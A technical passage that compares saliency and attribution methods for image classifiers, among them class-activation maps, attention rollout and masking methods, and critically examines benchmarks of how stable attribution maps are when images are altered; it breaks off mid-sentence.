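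Draelos and Carin show that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer of standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. These networks use global average pooling, which gives every cell of a feature map the same gradient, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging the gradients. To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling step.

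They tested these variants on 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2012 and measured how far each map lay from the locations the model used. HiResCAM's distance was always 0 because the proof makes the HiResCAM map itself the standard of comparison, so the zero is not an experimental finding. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 depending on the object and the network.

On the ResNet-34 variant, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the human-drawn outlines of objects slightly better than HiResCAM's (31.8% against 29.1%, measured as shared area divided by combined area). Paid raters who compared 250 pairs of maps judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Grad-CAM did better in both comparisons even though it departs from the network's arithmetic. In chest CT scans, its tendency towards larger, smoother maps was misleading because it marked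 the heart and the body wall for lung findings, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

### Maps that mark a region the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested class-activation methods on a network that cannot use the bottom of the image. They took VGG-16, removed its last pooling layer to get a 14 × 14 grid, and permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the bottom nine rows of the grid to the first dense layer. They trained the network on ImageNet, and it chose the right class for 66.5% of validation images, against 71.5% for the same network without this restriction.

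Nothing in the bottom 54 pixel rows of an image can affect the network's output, so a correct map is blank there. Each test image had one animal in the part the network can use and another of the same kind at the bottom. In one set of 100, each image combined the top 170 rows of one photograph with the bottom 54 rows of another. A second set of 100 came from an image generator and showed one animal stacked on the other.

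Taimeskhanov and colleagues divided the magnitude (the square root of the sum of squares) of the map in the bottom band by that of the whole map, then multiplied by 100. A uniform map scores 49, because the band is 24% of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. On the joined photographs, Grad-CAM scored 22.7, so it concentrated on the usable part but still placed clear scores in the band. HiResCAM scored 0.0. Results on the generated images were nearly the same.

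Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients explains the difference. A feature map that responds to fur is active on both animals. Its gradients are zero at the bottom, but those at the top can make the average positive, and Grad-CAM applies that average to the whole map. Computing the weights without gradients does not help. Score-CAM masks the photograph with each feature map and weights the map by the resulting class score, while Ablation-CAM deletes each map and records how far the score drops. They scored 19.9 and 21.0 because both still give each map one weight. Eigen-CAM, which finds the main pattern shared by the feature maps and ignores the class, scored 51.7, about the same as a uniform map.

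Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a small network with random weights and a disconnected lower half. With more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image isn't black, and its lower bound grows with the patch's brightness. The proof covers only untrained networks with one dense layer, so the result from the trained VGG-16 is stronger evidence.

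HiResCAM's maps contained another error despite its perfect score. When enlarged, they were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% cannot affect the network's output. The grid's five usable rows cover the top 80 pixel rows, but each cell also draws on pixels well outside its own square, so together the five rows respond to the top 170. Like all class-activation methods, HiResCAM assumes that a cell's score belongs only to the pixels directly beneath it. Mucsányi and colleagues call this assumption "a huge leap of trust", though they note that convolutional networks roughly preserve location.

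### Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and finer grids

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) aimed to mark all instances of an object when several appear in one photograph. It replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted sum of the positive ones:

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ aₖ(i, j) · ReLU(∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j))

Grad-CAM++ computes its coefficients aₖ(i, j) from a formula with second and third derivatives. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found errors in the derivation and computed the coefficients for 10,000 photographs on VGG-16. Nearly all were close to ½, so the method is effectively Grad-CAM without the negative gradients. A few were extremely far from ½, as low as −1,398,101, because the formula's denominator can come close to zero.

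Leaving out negative gradients makes maps highlight more of the image. If a feature map has activations (1, 1) and gradients (1, −3) at two locations, Grad-CAM gives it a weight of −1 and it drops out. Grad-CAM++ gives it a positive weight and highlights both locations, although their combined effect is to lower the score. Grad-CAM++ accordingly scored 28.8 in the masked-region test, worse than Grad-CAM.

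LayerCAM keeps a separate weight for each cell, as HiResCAM does, but sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives the formula as

LayerCAM(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ ReLU(∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)) · Aₖ(i, j))

LayerCAM sets negative gradients to zero, which correctly turns gradients of (3, −1) into (3, 0). It fails when feature maps contribute to the same cell with opposite signs. If one map contributes +2 and another −3, the cell lowers the score by 1, but LayerCAM assigns it a value of +2.

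*The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) reports results that fit this account. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM placed 30.5% of its total score inside the object's outline, compared with 20.3% for LayerCAM and 20.4% for Grad-CAM++. ResNet-50 has global average pooling, so LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both in effect drop every feature map with a negative weight and should give nearly the same result. On ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, LayerCAM scored higher than Grad-CAM, at 30.6% compared with 26.7%. A ranking of these methods on one architecture is therefore poor evidence of their ranking on another.

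LayerCAM is also meant for earlier layers, where the grid is finer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives 56 × 56 as a typical size. But earlier layers respond more to edges and textures than to whole objects, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM distinguished classes much less well in those layers. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) describes maps from earlier layers as more detailed but noisier. Domeniconi and colleagues multiply these maps by deeper ones to suppress the noise, and report better results on their own composite measure.

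Guided Grad-CAM multiplies an enlarged, coarse Grad-CAM map, which locates the relevant region, by a Guided Backpropagation map, which supplies the edges. Nie and colleagues showed that Guided Backpropagation mostly reconstructs the image regardless of the class, so sharp details in the combined map, such as a cat's whiskers, are weak evidence that the network used them.

### Attention maps in vision transformers

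ViT-B/16 divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each patch with a token. It also adds a class token, which the last layer uses to compute the class scores. In every layer, each token receives information from all the others, weighted by attention weights that are positive and sum to one. Each layer has twelve attention heads, each with its own weights.

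The attention weights of the last layer are a poor guide to the image because the tokens have already mixed. Suppose the class token takes everything from the token at the dog's position, but that token took 40% of its content from the lawn one layer earlier. The last layer's weights give the dog 100%, whereas tracing back one layer gives the dog 60% and the lawn 40%. Attention rollout does this through all L layers by multiplying matrices:

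R = Âₗ · … · Â₂ · Â₁, with Â = ½(A + I) in each layer and l = L

A is the layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads. The identity matrix I accounts for the skip connection, which adds each token's unchanged input to the attention output. The class token's row of R gives one score per patch.

Rollout does not use the class scores, so it produces the same map for "dog" and "frisbee". It also leaves out the tokens' content and the computation between attention layers. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) adds that averaging the heads blurs the result, because heads with nearly uniform attention dilute the more focused ones. This could explain the almost flat rollout maps that Nishankar and colleagues found.

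Gradient-weighted attention brings in the class. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, and then combines the layers much as rollout does:

Âᶜ = A ⊙ ∂y/∂A + I

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Some versions average the heads, while Ayyar and colleagues follow each head separately and keep only values well above that head's average. In their tests on photographs of Mexican buildings, weighting rollout by gradients improved the deletion score from 0.345 to 0.296 but worsened the stability score from 2.34 to 3.79. Lower is better for both scores, and results varied widely between images. Rollout is more stable partly because its map doesn't depend on the class.

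### High-norm tokens and false peaks

Attention maps also assume that a token still represents the patch it came from. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) showed that this assumption fails in many large transformers. About 2% of the patch tokens in one model had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These high-norm tokens mostly sat on plain background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. A simple classifier could identify the object in the photograph far better from a single high-norm token than from an ordinary one, but high-norm tokens contained less information about their own position and pixels.

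Darcet and colleagues concluded that some vision transformers reuse redundant background patches to store information about the whole image. Other tokens then attend strongly to these patches, so attention maps show bright spots in areas such as empty sky. These spots reflect the attention weights accurately, but they are misleading about the image because the information stored there came from elsewhere, possibly from the main object.

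To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues trained the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. The networks stored the global information in the registers instead, and the bright spots disappeared. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues avoided retraining by tracing the high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons and moving those neurons' large activations into an extra blank token while the network ran. Both remedies clean up the map, but the map leaves out whatever the class token reads from the extra tokens, because they have no position in the image.

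### Occlusion, RISE, LIME and Shapley values

Masking methods hide parts of the image and record how the class score changes. They need no access to gradients or feature maps. Because they alter the pixels directly, they also need not assume that a feature-map cell or token represents the pixels at the same position.

Occlusion covers one patch at a time, usually with grey, and gives it the score

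f(x) − f(x with the patch covered)

Patches of 32 × 32 pixels laid side by side produce a 7 × 7 map and require 49 extra runs of the network. Sliding the patch 8 pixels at a time takes 625 runs and makes the map smoother, but each value in the map still applies to a whole patch. Smaller patches give a finer grid, but covering one may barely change the network's score. Selvaraju and colleagues found that occlusion maps were very similar to Grad-CAM's in their cat-and-dog example, but occlusion required far more computation.

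RISE hides many places at once. The usual version draws a coarse random grid, often 7 × 7, in which each cell is visible with probability ½, then enlarges it smoothly and shifts it by a random amount. The score of pixel p is the average class score over N such masks, weighted by how visible p was:

RISE(p) = Σₙ f(x ⊙ mₙ) · mₙ(p) / (N · E[m])

Here mₙ(p) is the visibility of p in mask n, from 0 to 1, and E[m] is the average visibility. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE in 2018, using 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

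LIME first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are groups of adjacent pixels with similar colours. It hides random sets of them and fits a linear model to the resulting class scores:

f ≈ β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ

where zⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The coefficient βⱼ becomes the superpixel's score. Samples closer to the intact photograph count for more in the fit. Superpixels follow the edges in the image, so a LIME map tends to have crisp, object-shaped borders even if its scores are arbitrary. If the network used only the dog's nose but the superpixel covers the whole head, the whole head lights up.

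When applied to image regions, the Shapley method reveals them one at a time on a blank image and averages the change in the class score that each region causes over every possible order. With 49 regions there are about 560 trillion combinations of revealed and hidden regions, so software samples random orders. The changes in any order add up to f(x) − f(blank), so the scores satisfy completeness after a single sample. Completeness therefore does not show that enough orders were sampled. KernelSHAP estimates the same values with a regression like LIME's but with different sample weights.

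This table shows how much the methods differ on a classifier that outputs 1 if either a muzzle or a tail is visible, and 0 otherwise. It assumes that RISE and LIME keep each region visible half the time, and that LIME weights all samples equally.

| Method | Muzzle | Tail | Patch of lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| LIME | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 0 |

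Occlusion misses both the muzzle and the tail because covering one leaves the other visible. RISE gives the irrelevant lawn 0.75 because three quarters of the masks that show it also show the muzzle or the tail. Rescaling the map removes this constant but not the sampling noise. LIME matches the Shapley values here only because it weights all the masked samples equally. As more of the weight goes to samples close to the intact photograph, its coefficients for the muzzle and the tail shrink to 0, as in occlusion. RISE, LIME and sampled Shapley maps also vary between runs on the same photograph.

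### What hidden pixels do to the network

Masked photographs are unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so the class score may fall because the muzzle is hidden or because the network responds oddly to the edges of the mask. Occlusion changes the photograph least. RISE hides about half of it every time, and Shapley sampling includes almost entirely blank images, for which a classifier's output means little. The fill colour matters, as the reference input does in Integrated Gradients, because a grey patch over a grey wall hides almost nothing.

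*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) found little benefit from filling masked areas with more natural content. The study trained a second network to produce masks so that the classifier still recognized the class from the visible part but was uncertain when given the hidden part. Boxes drawn from the masks were wrong for 36.1% of images with no filling, 36.2% with blurring, and 39.4% and 39.6% with two networks that paint in missing areas. These figures measure agreement with human boxes, so they do not settle which filling is most faithful. A network that paints well may also restore the feature that the mask removed, such as a dog's muzzle.

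A mask trained against one fixed classifier can change the classifier's score without marking anything sensible, because tiny, meaningless changes can fool classifiers. Phang and colleagues got better boxes, with an error of 33.2%, by training masks against a changing pool of classifiers. They acknowledge that such a mask shows what any classifier might use and may be unsuitable for explaining a particular one.

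### The methods side by side

In the table, "layer grid" means the grid of the layer the user chooses, typically 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 for the last convolutional layer.

| Method | Native resolution | Random draws | Main settings | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Pixel | No | How to combine colour channels | Saturation; speckle in deep networks |
| Gradient times input | Pixel | No | Which colour the pipeline encodes as zero | Saturation; no credit for zero-valued pixels |
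| SmoothGrad | Pixel, averaged over noisy copies | Yes | Noise level, number of copies | Noise can leave the valid brightness range |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixel | Only with random references | Reference input, path, steps | No credit for pixels that match the reference |
| Guided Backpropagation | Pixel | No | Few | Redraws the image, whatever the class |
| DeepLIFT | Pixel | No | Reference input | Map can differ between equivalent networks |
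| LRP | Pixel | No | Rule for each layer | Some rules give nearly the same map for every class |
| AttnLRP | Patch, after combining channels | No | Rules, how to combine channels | Combined scores lose their sign |
| Sharing Ratio Decomposition | Pixel, but classes differ only on the last layer's grid | No | Class weighting of grid positions | Cannot separate classes within a cell |
| CAM | Last layer's grid | No | Few | Requires global average pooling; coarse |
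| Grad-CAM | Layer grid | No | Layer | Averaging can mark regions the network did not use |
| Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM | Layer grid | No | Layer | Same as Grad-CAM, at higher cost |
| Grad-CAM++ | Layer grid | No | Layer | Ignores negative gradients |
| LayerCAM | Layer grid | No | Layer | Ignores negative gradients; noisy in early layers |
| HiResCAM | Layer grid | No | Layer | Guarantee holds only before a single dense layer |
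| Guided Grad-CAM | Pixel, within a coarse region | No | Layer | Fine detail hardly depends on the class |
| Attention rollout | Patch | No | How to combine heads | Same map for every class; false peaks |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Patch | No | How to combine and filter heads | False peaks at high-norm tokens |
| Occlusion | Covered patch | No | Patch size, step, fill | Misses evidence that has a substitute |
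| Trained masks | Up to a pixel | During training | Objective, fill, mask size penalty | Masks can exploit quirks of the classifier |
| RISE | Cell of the random mask | Yes | Cell size, visibility, number of masks | Background noise; half-hidden images |
| LIME | Superpixel | Yes | Superpixels, sample weights, fill | Borders follow the image, not the network |
| Sampled Shapley values | Chosen region | Yes | Regions, fill, number of orders | Relies on scores for nearly blank images |

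## Measuring stability when the image changes

Evaluators measure a map's stability by altering a photograph slightly, computing a map for each version and scoring the difference between the two maps. Researchers score that difference in several ways, and the choice can greatly affect the result. Grad-CAM is the most stable method in every setting of one 2026 benchmark, but it is less stable than the plain gradient in another.

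### Distances between maps

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the map by the change in the image and take the worst case among nearby images:

L(x) = max ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

M(x) is the map for image x, treated as a list of numbers, and ‖·‖ is the length of such a list (the square root of the sum of squares). L(x) is the local Lipschitz constant, and a lower value means a more stable map. Nobody can try every x′, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimiser that tried 200 altered copies per image, or 40 for the slower methods. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, it found a copy that looks almost identical to the original. The probability that a ResNet gave to "bull mastiff" moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map looked very different.

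The division causes trouble in ReLU networks. The gradient of ReLU(x) is 0 just below x = 0 and 1 just above it. Two inputs at −0.001 and 0.001 give a ratio of 1/0.002 = 500, and moving them closer together makes it as large as one likes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, therefore leave the division out and call the result max-sensitivity:

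SENS(x) = max ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

In the ReLU example this maximum is 1, however close the inputs are. Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum from 50 randomly altered copies of each image, with no pixel changed by more than 0.1. They first rescale every map to length 1, so two maps with no overlap are √2 (about 1.41) apart.

On ImageNet, gradient times input scored 1.16 and Integrated Gradients 0.93. Averaging the maps over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, cut these scores to 0.59 and 0.48. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, averaging did not help gradient times input, which stayed at 1.15.

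Neither formula considers what the model did with the altered copy. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, propose *relative stability*, which compares the percentage change in the map with a change of the evaluator's choice:

RS(x) = max ‖(M(x) − M(x′)) / M(x)‖ / max(D, ε_min)

The division by M(x) is done cell by cell. D can be the percentage change in the input, the percentage change in the model's internal activations, or the plain change in its raw class scores. The small constant ε_min keeps the denominator above zero. Like the other two measures, RS measures instability, so higher values are worse.

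Dividing by the change in the class scores makes sense when the model's scores are themselves unstable. But if the scores hardly change, as in the bull mastiff example, D can fall below ε_min, and the result then depends on that constant, which the evaluator picked. Agarwal and colleagues tested relative stability only on tabular data about credit, bail and income. On those data, SmoothGrad was the most stable method when they compared map changes with changes in activations or class scores.

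### Similarity scores and a worked example

Other measures ask how alike two maps are, so higher is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from work on image quality. It compares the average, the spread and the pattern of two maps A and B within small windows, and then averages over the windows:

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + c₁)(2σ_AB + c₂) / ((μ_A² + μ_B² + c₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂))

Here μ is the mean in the window, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. SSIM is 1 in any window where both maps are blank, so two mostly empty maps can get a high score because their backgrounds match.

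Spearman correlation uses only the order of the scores. With no ties among n cells, and dᵢ as the difference between cell i's ranks in the two maps, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Rank correlation runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for the same order, and it counts every cell equally, including thousands of background pixels whose order doesn't matter. Top-k overlap uses only the k highest cells of each map. It divides the number of cells in both sets by the number in either set.

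Suppose a map has six cells, and these are its scores before and after the image changes:

A = (0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0)

B = (0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0)

The ranks in A are 1 to 6 and those in B are 2, 1, 5, 3, 4, 6. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. The top three cells are the first, second and third in A, and the first, second and fourth in B. Two of the four cells that appear in either top three appear in both.

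| Measure | Result | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.37 | Lower |
| Distance after scaling both maps to length 1 | 0.31 | Lower |
| Percentage change in the map (first five cells) | 1.35 | Lower |
| SSIM, with all six cells as one window | 0.89 | Higher |
| Spearman correlation | 0.77 | Higher |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.50 | Higher |

This map is stable when measured by SSIM, but top-3 overlap on the same pair of maps shows that half of the important region changed.

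The percentage change covers only five cells because the sixth would require dividing 0 by 0. The least important of the five went from 0.1 to 0.2, a change of 100%, and accounts for more than half of the sum of squares behind the value of 1.35. This could be a serious problem for Grad-CAM maps, whose final ReLU sets many cells to exactly zero, unless the software adds a constant to that division too.

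### Which pairs should count

If a model classifies a photograph as "dog" but an altered copy as "cat", the maps for the two predictions should differ. Counting that difference as instability blames the attribution method for a change in the model's prediction. Evaluators therefore keep only pairs of images that the model assigns to the same class. Agarwal and colleagues' formula already includes this condition.

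A network can still predict the same class through different internal computation, as Agarwal and colleagues show with a small network that separates points on two circles. The network gave every altered point the same class as the original, but its internal activations for some of them looked like those for the other class. A stricter filter would require the same class and also limit how much the predicted probability may change.

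Filtering also changes which images an evaluator scores. If one network's prediction stays the same on a third of the rotated photographs, those are probably the easier ones. A network whose prediction stays the same on two thirds is then scored on a harder set, so the two networks' stability scores are not strictly comparable. Comparisons between attribution methods on the same network don't have this problem, because all the methods are scored on the same pairs.

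### Moving the second map back

Some changes to an image, such as a shift, move the object, and a correct map moves with it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) distinguish this property, equivariance, from invariance, where the map stays exactly the same, as it should when only the brightness changes.

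Comparing the maps without realignment can give a low score to a map that follows its object perfectly. Suppose a map marks a block 32 pixels wide, and the block moves with its object through a 20-pixel shift. Without realignment, the two blocks share a strip 12 pixels wide out of the 52 they cover together, so their overlap is 12/52, or about 0.23. With realignment it is 1, as long as the block stays inside the image.

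A small image shift reduces overlap less for coarse saliency maps than for fine ones. After a 1-pixel shift, a block 32 pixels wide has an intersection over union of 31/33 = 0.94 with its old position, while a peak one pixel wide has 0. A test that doesn't realign the maps before comparing them therefore scores maps with low native resolution as more stable, even when the coarse and fine maps both follow the object exactly.

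Coarse grids also average out speckle. Suppose each pixel's score is a signal plus noise of equal variance. The signal is the same in both maps and constant within each 32 × 32 cell, while the noise is independent across pixels and maps. The pixel maps then have a Pearson correlation of 0.5. Averaging the 1,024 pixels in each cell raises it to 0.999 without adding any information about the model. Real speckle isn't independent from pixel to pixel, so the gain in practice will be smaller.

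Realignment can introduce errors. Undoing a mirror flip is exact, but rotating a map back blends neighbouring pixels, and the evaluator has to exclude the corners that left the frame. A Grad-CAM map with a 7 × 7 grid of 32-pixel cells can't exactly follow a 20-pixel shift in the image, so even a good map may lose some agreement after realignment.

### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS; Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, April 2026) is the largest test of attribution stability under ordinary image changes among the studies discussed here. It covers Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley-style values by sampling gradients. The study applies these methods to ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16, using about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MS COCO, a set of everyday scenes with several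 objects each.

They altered each image in five ways: a 15° rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 1.5-fold increase in brightness, strong random noise (σ = 0.15) and JPEG compression at quality 40. They kept only the pairs of original and altered images for which the model's prediction stayed the same, then compared the two attribution maps using SSIM, Spearman correlation and the overlap of their top 100 values. The composite score is the average of these three measures, with the correlation first rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

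| Method | SSIM, ImageNet | Rescaled Spearman, ImageNet | Top-100 overlap, ImageNet | Composite, ImageNet | Composite, CIFAR-10 | Composite, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

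Grad-CAM ranked first in all 12 combinations of dataset and network. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its coarse grid filters out small changes, which fits the arithmetic above. They also conclude that the choice of method matters more than the choice of network.

They label the second column "Spearman", but the composites are correct only if its values are already rescaled. Converting back gives a correlation of 0.93 for Grad-CAM and only 0.21 for Integrated Gradients. Someone who reads the printed 0.603 as a correlation would think Integrated Gradients preserves the order of its scores moderately well, when it hardly does. Its SSIM of 0.706 looks much better, probably because large parts of its maps are nearly flat in both versions.

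### Problems in the FASS data

FASS compares the maps without realigning them. A 15° rotation moves a point halfway between the centre and the edge of the image by about 15 pixels, and a point at the edge by about 29. Both shifts are smaller than one Grad-CAM cell but many times the width of a pixel-level detail, so the rotation scores favour Grad-CAM for a reason largely unrelated to stability.

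The COCO results have a different problem. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced each network's final layer with an untrained one that has 80 outputs, so the "predicted class" on COCO comes from random weights. The COCO scores therefore don't measure the stability of explanations for a trained classifier's decisions. The random layer may also explain why ResNet-50's predicted class stayed the same for 88% of rotated COCO images but only 59% of rotated ImageNet images, since such a layer can easily favour the same output for most photographs.

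The most suspicious numbers are the shares of predictions that survived. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives these figures for ImageNet:

| Change to the image | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 70.1% | 70.5% | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| Rotation | 58.8% | 58.4% | 68.3% | 35.7% |
| Shift, brightness or JPEG (each) | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

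A classifier that picked one of 1,000 classes at random would match its earlier answer 0.1% of the time. It is very hard to believe that four good classifiers did no better than this after ordinary JPEG compression, as these figures imply, when they kept most of their answers under plainly visible noise.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute the changed predictions to black borders after the shift, saturated pixels after the brightness change and block artefacts after compression. The border explanation fails because a 15° rotation blacks out about 10% of the image, slightly more than the 9% lost to a 20-pixel shift, yet most predictions on three of the four networks survived the rotation. A fault in how the software prepared the altered images seems more likely. Before using these results, readers should check the rates against ResNet-50's known accuracy on ImageNet-C, a standard set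 of corrupted ImageNet photographs that includes JPEG compression.

Other figures don't fit together either:

- The paper puts the smallest group of surviving pairs at 553, but 0.1% of its 40,000 ImageNet photographs is only 40.
- It gives an average survival rate of 63.3% for ImageNet. That is the average over rotation and noise alone. Over all five changes it is about 25%, whereas the 11.5% for CIFAR-10 does cover all five.
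- Grad-CAM's ImageNet composite of 0.722 is lower than the score for any of the four networks that went into it, the lowest of which is 0.790.

Only rotation and noise left enough pairs to be worth analysing. Averaging the supplement's scores over the four networks for these two changes gives:

| Method | ImageNet, rotation | ImageNet, noise | CIFAR-10, rotation | CIFAR-10, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
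| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Grad-CAM still leads on every network. Noise doesn't move the object, so the lack of realignment can't explain Grad-CAM's lead under noise. The rest of the ranking is less certain, since Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP are tied in three of the four columns. The paper's claim that rotation disturbs maps more than noise for every method and dataset fails for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10.

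The ImageNet noise column deserves the most weight. It supports the claim that Grad-CAM maps change less under strong noise than maps from the other three methods.

### A benchmark with the opposite result

Kowsar and colleagues measured max-sensitivity for eleven methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with every map rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Lower scores are better. Kowsar and colleagues report these values in their supplement, where CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions:

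| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.000 | 0.467 | 0.494 |
| IG-IDGI (Integrated Gradients with a noise filter) | 0.120 | 0.641 | 0.153 |
| Integrated Gradients + SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.152 | 0.204 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.223 | 0.338 | 0.352 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.350 | 0.256 | 0.339 |
| Input gradient | 0.477 | 0.336 | 0.351 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.575 | 0.400 | 0.299 |
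| SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.897 | 0.814 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM is less stable than both Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient, although FASS rates it far more stable than Integrated Gradients on the same network and dataset. SmoothGrad is the least stable method on all three networks, but Yeh and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues both found that it improves stability. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's maps have a bounded Lipschitz constant, which shrinks as the noise level σ grows.

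The proof concerns the exact average over all possible noise. Kowsar and colleagues averaged only 25 noisy copies, so if the software draws new noise for each map, two maps of the same photograph will differ slightly. Yeh and colleagues used 200 copies, which leaves much less of this random error. That may account for part of the disagreement about SmoothGrad, but it can't explain any disagreement about Grad-CAM, which uses no random numbers.

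### Does the distance penalise dense maps?

Another possible cause is how each benchmark scales its maps. Suppose one map gives 100 pixels a score of 1, a second gives 10,000 pixels a score of 1, and all other pixels score 0. If every nonzero score drops by 10%, the Euclidean distance between the original and changed maps is 0.1 × √100 = 1 for the first and 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 for the second. Both maps changed by the same proportion, but the second looks ten times less stable. Dividing each distance by the length of the original map gives 0.1 in both cases.

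An absolute distance penalises dense maps, such as Grad-CAM's broad blobs. SmoothGrad's maps may also be dense. A plain gradient map usually has a few extreme pixels, and scaling by those squeezes all other values into a narrow range. SmoothGrad's averaging removes the extremes, so the remaining values spread over a wider range and can differ more. Yeh and colleagues avoided this effect by scaling every map to length 1.

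The published scores don't establish whether density explains the ranking, and some are evidence against it. Adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients lowered the score on all three networks. Grad-CAM beat the plain gradient on CLIP, where its maps are presumably just as coarse.

The scores may not be plain distances. Two maps of 224 × 224 values between 0 and 1 can be as much as 224 apart, so a distance of 0.575 would mean a typical change of under 0.003 per pixel. That seems far too small for methods with a reputation for instability. On a set of abdominal scans, occlusion has an average score of 0.898 and a standard deviation of 0.30, as it would if every image scored exactly 0 or 1. The same is true on two other medical sets. Kowsar and colleagues probably capped or rescaled the distances in a way that their formula omits.

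Occlusion's score of 0.000 on ResNet-50 is also odd. Kowsar and colleagues attribute it to the method's deterministic sliding window, but determinism only means that the same image always gets the same map, and the plain gradient is deterministic too. Altering an image normally changes the class scores with and without each patch, and so changes the map. Occlusion scored 0.467 on ViT-Base with the same window. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added noise to handwritten digits and found that occlusion was one of the methods whose maps changed most.

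Elsewhere in the tables, two of the six measures, PIC and AIC, have averages and standard deviations that match to three decimals in every row. This is clearly an error, because PIC tracks the model's confidence as parts of a blurred image are restored, while AIC tracks whether its answer is correct. One column is presumably a copy of the other, so the overall ranking, which averages all six measures, counts the same scores twice.

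Given these problems, the sensitivity column is weak evidence that Grad-CAM is unstable on ResNet-50. FASS also has serious faults, but its noise results use three similarity scores that do not grow with the density of the map. Grad-CAM leads on all three ImageNet averages. A fair rerun would apply the same noise to the same images, scale the maps the same way and also compare them on a common 7 × 7 grid.

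### Comparing the map's change with the model's change

A constant map gets a perfect score on even a well-designed similarity measure. To address this, *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) also requires maps to change when the model's prediction changes. Its *consistency* score is the average SSIM between maps over image pairs with the same prediction, with the maps realigned after flips, shifts and rotations. COSE therefore combined filtering by prediction with realignment three years before FASS.

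Their *sensitivity* score is the average of 1 − SSIM over pairs in which the answer changed. Unlike with max-sensitivity, a higher score is better. The answer can change because of the image or because of the model. To test changes in the model, Daroya and colleagues save copies of a network at different points in its training and compare the copies' maps for the same photograph. They prefer this to replacing weights with random numbers because it produces models that a user might have.

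COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

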